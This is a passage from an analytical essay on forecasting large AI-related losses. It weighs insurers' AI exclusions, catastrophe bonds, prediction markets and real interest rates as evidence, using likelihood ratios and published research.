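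Most of the exclusions occur in futures without a large AI loss, which also limits the update. If insurers would exclude AI 60% of the time when no large loss is coming, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, even if they always exclude it when one is coming. A 5% forecast then can't rise above 8.1%.

### Where could the two probabilities come from?

The earlier history doesn't help much in setting these two probabilities. Insurers had widely excluded the risk beforehand in only one of the three large losses (COVID-19), which suggests that the probability of an exclusion before a large loss is nearer 0.33 than 0.9. Estimating the other probability requires a count of new risks that never caused a large loss, including those insurers didn't bother to exclude, and nobody has made that count. Insurers did exclude two such risks, year 2000 failures and electromagnetic fields. If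 there were four such risks, insurers excluded half of them, and the ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.7, so an exclusion would be slightly reassuring. If there were 20, insurers excluded a tenth of them, and the ratio is 3.3.

Insurers have also discussed AI more widely than most of those risks, so it may be better to start from their motives. Suppose insurers would exclude AI with probability *q* for reasons unrelated to a large loss, such as missing data or the wish to keep an option open. Suppose also that if a large loss is coming, they notice the danger three-quarters of the time and exclude AI for that reason. The table shows the result for three values of *q*.

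| Chance that other motives alone produce the exclusions (*q*) | Likelihood ratio | A 5% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 27% | 3 | 13.6% |

The bottom row is hard to defend given the rival explanations for the exclusions. ISO routinely drafts new forms every year, filing them is cheap, AI lawsuits were rising, and insurers had learned from the Merck case not to rely on old wording. It would be surprising if these factors together had only a 27% chance of producing AI exclusions.

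The table also overrates insurers' judgment, because it assumes they never raise a false alarm about a harmless risk. They did so over the year 2000 computer bug. If *q* is 60% and insurers would raise a false alarm 40% of the time, the probability of exclusions without a large loss rises from 0.6 to 0.76. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and the forecast rises only to 5.9%.

### The case for a larger update

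Nuclear power is the best example of insurers judging a rare danger better than the experts did. Trout describes a 1981 study which found that the premiums insurers charged for reactors implied serious core damage about once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government-commissioned Rasmussen Report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

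Part of a premium covers expenses, profit and a margin for risk, so the insurers' estimate may have been lower than 1 in 400. But even if only a fifth of the premium was for expected losses, their estimate would have been 1 in 2,000, ten times the official figure.

Trout argues from this and other cases that insurers are competent at pricing dangers they know about but can't measure, and fail badly with those they haven't thought of. Life insurers, for example, had long included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while many business interruption insurers had not considered long lockdowns. Insurers now plainly know that AI is a danger. If Trout is right, their record on September 11 is not a fair guide to how they will judge AI, and a forecaster should trust them more than the five episodes suggest.

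This is a serious argument, and someone who accepts all of it might use a ratio of 3. But the nuclear evidence came from a price, while most of the evidence on AI consists of refusals to insure. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, two years before the study, so insurers may already have learned from it. They also knew the reactors well, because American nuclear insurers formed a single pool, inspected each site and charged more for those they rated as riskier. Trout reports that their ratings correlated with the nuclear regulator's reports. Few insurers of ordinary businesses have inspected a customer's AI system.

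His distinction is also easier to apply in hindsight. Insurers knew about the year 2000 problem, and actuaries who studied it still expected at least $15 billion in losses that never came.

### The case for no update

A forecaster should update on an exclusion only if it reflects information the forecaster didn't already have. Insurers seem to have little private data on AI losses, and they read the same forecasts as everyone else. Trout and colleagues, for example, include contributors from AI companies as well as from insurers. When they discuss catastrophes, they cite the rapid growth in the tasks that AI agents can complete alone and experts' warnings about losing control of advanced systems. An underwriter who excluded AI after reading this would be acting on AI researchers' worries. A forecaster who had already read those researchers would count their worries twice by treating the exclusion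 as new evidence.

Some exclusions may be intended to influence forecasters. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to exclude the AI catastrophes they now cover silently, partly as a way of "signaling to all market participants the need to better prepare". If an insurer follows that advice, its exclusion is partly a public warning and doesn't simply reveal what the insurer privately believes.

Catastrophes that nobody has imagined pose a further problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't assign a probability to a harm they haven't identified, and that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. Both difficulties apply to underwriters too.

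Given these arguments, the update should be small but probably not zero. Many people read alarming forecasts and do nothing, so if insurers risk losing customers because of what they read, that is some evidence that people with money at stake found the forecasts credible. A few insurers have also tested AI systems themselves. A ratio of about 1.2 seems reasonable, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 1.5.

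The forecaster should also count evidence that points the other way. Reinsurers apparently renewed most treaties in 2026 without a general AI exclusion, and at lower prices. Competition explains much of this, so the renewals are weak evidence, and their likelihood ratio might be 0.9. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.9 gives 1.08, and the forecast would be 5.4% instead of 5.9%.

### Why sixty insurers are not sixty witnesses

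If one insurer's exclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a forecaster can multiply by 1.5 again for each additional insurer only if the exclusions are independent evidence. Multiplying this way for ten insurers would give a ratio of about 58 and raise the forecast from 5% to 75%. With 60 insurers, the loss would seem practically certain.

That multiplication is valid only if each insurer would have reached its decision without the others. But they took their wording from ISO, buy reinsurance from many of the same companies, and read the same news stories about one another's filings. Once the first insurer has excluded AI, the second is very likely to follow whether or not a large loss is coming. Suppose it follows with probability 0.95 if the loss is coming and 0.93 if it isn't. Its exclusion then has a ratio of only 1.02. Ten such insurers would raise the forecast to 8.7%, and most of the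 increase would come from the first.

Even this may be too much, because the first insurer was also reacting to public information. The simplest remedy is to count all the exclusions together as one piece of evidence, as the ratio of 1.2 does. The same applies to news coverage, since ten articles about AIG's filing are evidence of only one filing.

A forecaster would learn more from an insurer that broke with the others. If one company had tested AI systems for years and then stopped covering them while its rivals were expanding, there would be good reason to think it had learned something. Carpenter and colleagues make a related recommendation for studying AI catastrophes, which is to have one group write detailed scenarios and another estimate the losses as an underwriter would. They found value in keeping the two groups independent.

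### Which signals deserve more weight?

An insurer's action is informative if the insurer probably wouldn't take it unless it expected a large loss. The ratios below are rough judgements about the chance that a single failure hits many policies.

| What an insurer does | Why it might do this anyway | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Warns publicly about AI | Warnings are free and may help it sell cover | 1.0 to 1.1 |
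| Files a blanket exclusion | Filing is cheap and keeps an option open | 1.1 |
| Attaches a blanket exclusion while rivals offer cover | It lacks data on ordinary AI claims | 1.3 |
| Attaches a clause that excludes only shared failures | It can't afford the capital, however small the risk | 1.5 |
| Charges sharply more for shared failures, but not for ordinary AI claims | Capital has become scarcer | 2 to 3 |

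A forecaster can't multiply these ratios for one insurer, because an insurer that attaches an exclusion has usually filed it first. The forecaster should use only the ratio for the insurer's most informative action.

Missing data alone can't explain why an insurer would single out shared failures, so Chubb's exclusion of "widespread" incidents is better evidence than ISO's blanket exclusions that an insurer is worried about accumulation. This is true even though the narrower exclusion loses the insurer fewer customers. We can still infer little from it about how likely such losses are.

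The research on AI threats supports paying special attention to such clauses. Leung and colleagues examined three kinds of AI risk that ordinary insurance handles badly. The first is a system design that attackers can easily exploit, which the researchers think companies should fix before buying insurance. The second is deliberate misconduct, such as lying to investors about AI, which insurers have long refused to cover. The third is the dependence of many businesses on a few AI models, and it is the only one the researchers considered a new limit on what can be insured.

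An insurer can enforce such a clause only if it can prove where a failure began. Trout and colleagues point out that this requires detailed logs from the customer's AI system. If insurers start requiring those logs and recording which model each customer uses, they are spending money on the problem, which would be better evidence of concern than the clause alone.

Prices are better evidence than refusals, but a single price is hard to interpret when nobody knows how much of it is loading, the amount added to expected losses. A change in the gap between two prices is easier to interpret. Suppose an insurer charges $2,000 to cover ordinary AI mistakes and another $1,000 to include shared failures. If the extra charge rises to $5,000 in a year while the base price stays the same, higher expenses or missing data on everyday claims can't be the reason. Either the insurer has become more worried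 about shared failures, or the capital to cover them has become scarcer. The forecaster could check the second possibility by looking at the price of hurricane cover, which needs the same kind of capital.

### More lawsuits

The exclusions fit a forecast of more AI lawsuits very well. They remove coverage for ordinary claims, and AIG told regulators that it expected claims to increase. A forecaster who knew nothing else might start with a 60% chance of a further rise next year, apply a likelihood ratio of 2, and reach 75%.

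The exclusions predict a rise in AI lawsuits better than they predict any other loss, but this is also where a forecaster needs them least, because anyone can look up the lawsuits. A forecaster who knows how fast they multiplied in 2025 might already put the chance of a further rise at 90%. Insurers were reacting to those same suits, so the exclusions add little new information. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 would raise the forecast only to 91%.

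### One failure on thousands of policies

The ratio of 1.2 applies to this kind of loss. A failure would cost insurers $10 billion only if it led to full payments on 10,000 policies with $1 million limits, or on fewer policies with higher limits.

The exclusions also make forecasts harder to score, because they reduce what insurers would pay. Suppose a faulty model causes losses that would have cost insurers $15 billion under 2024 policy wording. If exclusions remove 40% of that, insurers pay $9 billion, and a forecaster who predicted an insured loss above $10 billion is wrong, even though the failure was just as bad. If the exclusions spread, they could lower the chance of a large *insured* loss while giving forecasters reason to slightly raise their estimate of the chance of a large total loss. A forecaster who cares about the damage should forecast total losses, insured or not.

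### A catastrophe for society

Insurance terms would barely change if insurers came to expect a catastrophe. Most policies last a year, so an insurer that feared a disaster in 2032 could sell cover for 2027 at the usual price and stop selling later. Policy limits cap each payment. Standard policies also exclude war and nuclear accidents, so an insurer hardly needs an AI clause to avoid paying for a war that AI helped start. Many property policies exclude losses from viruses too, and the exclusion that ISO wrote in 2006 would probably apply if someone used AI to design a pathogen and governments closed restaurants in response.

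Limited liability can also make an insurer less careful about extreme losses, because its owners can lose only what they invested. The insurer collects premiums in every year without a catastrophe, and if one happens, its customers and the public bear most of the cost. So selling AI cover without a catastrophe exclusion is not good evidence that an insurer thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

The losses at issue are far larger than the insurance market could cover. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone, and they write that "no institution can insure" human extinction.

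The exclusions could still matter indirectly, if a failure that caused losses on thousands of policies would suggest that people control AI badly. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a societal catastrophe at 1%, and thinks it is twice as likely if such a failure happens as if it doesn't. Raising the chance of the failure from 5% to 6% then raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to about 1.01%. No forecaster can estimate the chance of catastrophe precisely enough for that difference to matter.

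### Catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

Some other markets, such as catastrophe bonds, avoid part of this problem. Investors in these bonds put up the full amount in advance, and a trust holds it. The sponsor can collect even if insurers go bankrupt, so limited liability doesn't distort the price as it does for an insurer. If a bond paid 6% a year more than a safe investment, and investors wanted three times their expected loss, they would be estimating the yearly chance of losing everything at about 2%.

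Investors might want much more than three times their expected loss to hold a bond that covers AI disasters. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually hurt their shares, but an AI disaster probably would. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's launch. A bond that fails just as an investor's shares collapse has to offer a higher return, which could exaggerate the probability of the disaster.

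A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a named event happens. Traders could bet directly on whether a shared AI failure will cost more than $10 billion by 2031, a probability that no insurance price measures directly. Trout suggests that such markets might one day help a government set premiums for a catastrophe backstop, but says they need considerable work first.

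Traders have little incentive to correct a market price that overstates a small probability. Suppose the contract trades at 5 cents and a trader believes the true chance is 2%. The trader can bet against the event by paying 95 cents now for an expected 98 cents in five years, a return of about 0.6% a year, which is less than a savings account might pay. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, the trader will leave the price at 5 cents. The problem is worse for extinction, because a contract that pays out only when everyone is dead is worthless at any probability.

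### What interest rates might reveal

Interest rates could in principle reflect even the chance of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer soon, and also if they expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise in both cases. A simple textbook formula shows how:

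*r = ρ + γg + δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and the chance of extinction is zero, the interest rate is 3%. The rate rises to 13% if growth rises to 12%, or if growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 10%.

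A forecaster therefore couldn't tell from a high rate which of the two outcomes investors expected. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) prove a more general version of this in *Pricing Transformative AI*. In their model, extinction (which they call "doom") and an end to scarcity ("bliss") have identical effects on asset prices.

In their original online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong about it. Rates have risen since. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He said this was evidence against growth reaching around 30% a year soon, and that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to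 detect.

Investors could also believe that AI poses an alarming risk of extinction without anyone being able to detect that belief in long-term interest rates. In the formula, a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 25% chance adds just under one point. Halperin estimated that long-term rates had risen by much more than that, three to four points, since the depths of the pandemic, mostly because of monetary policy.

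By August 2026, the 30-year real rate had risen to around 3%. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that investors attributed much of the rise to borrowing. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds so far that year, double the total for 2025, and the American government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. AI may therefore have raised interest rates because companies were borrowing to build data centres, whatever investors think of its long-term effects.

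Economists disagree about how falls in AI shares affect long-term bond yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and concluded that government deficits were really driving yields. But MarketWatch reported in *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) that yields had fallen sharply during October's sell-off, as investors bought government bonds for safety. A fall in AI shares can therefore lower yields without changing anyone's view of economic growth or extinction.

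Critics also dispute the theory. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. His model allows for differences between households, so if AI mainly enriches people who own shares, for example, everyone else may want to save more. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), models a race to build up wealth before AI arrives and finds that one-year rates would rise to between 10% and 16%. Maresca reached opposite results by changing the assumptions, so a forecaster needs to choose a model before drawing any conclusion from interest rates.

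Share prices are also hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that fast growth might raise them and fear of extinction would lower them, so the two effects could cancel out. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) adds that investors may buy AI shares as a hedge. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might pay a high price for shares that would do well if that happened, even if they don't expect it to.

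Changes in yields around particular events may be more informative than the level of yields. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, updated in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates on which leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, these falls would mean that the average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.1 percentage points.

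It would be odd if faster AI progress made investors think both extremes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The pattern also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around a typical release of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.
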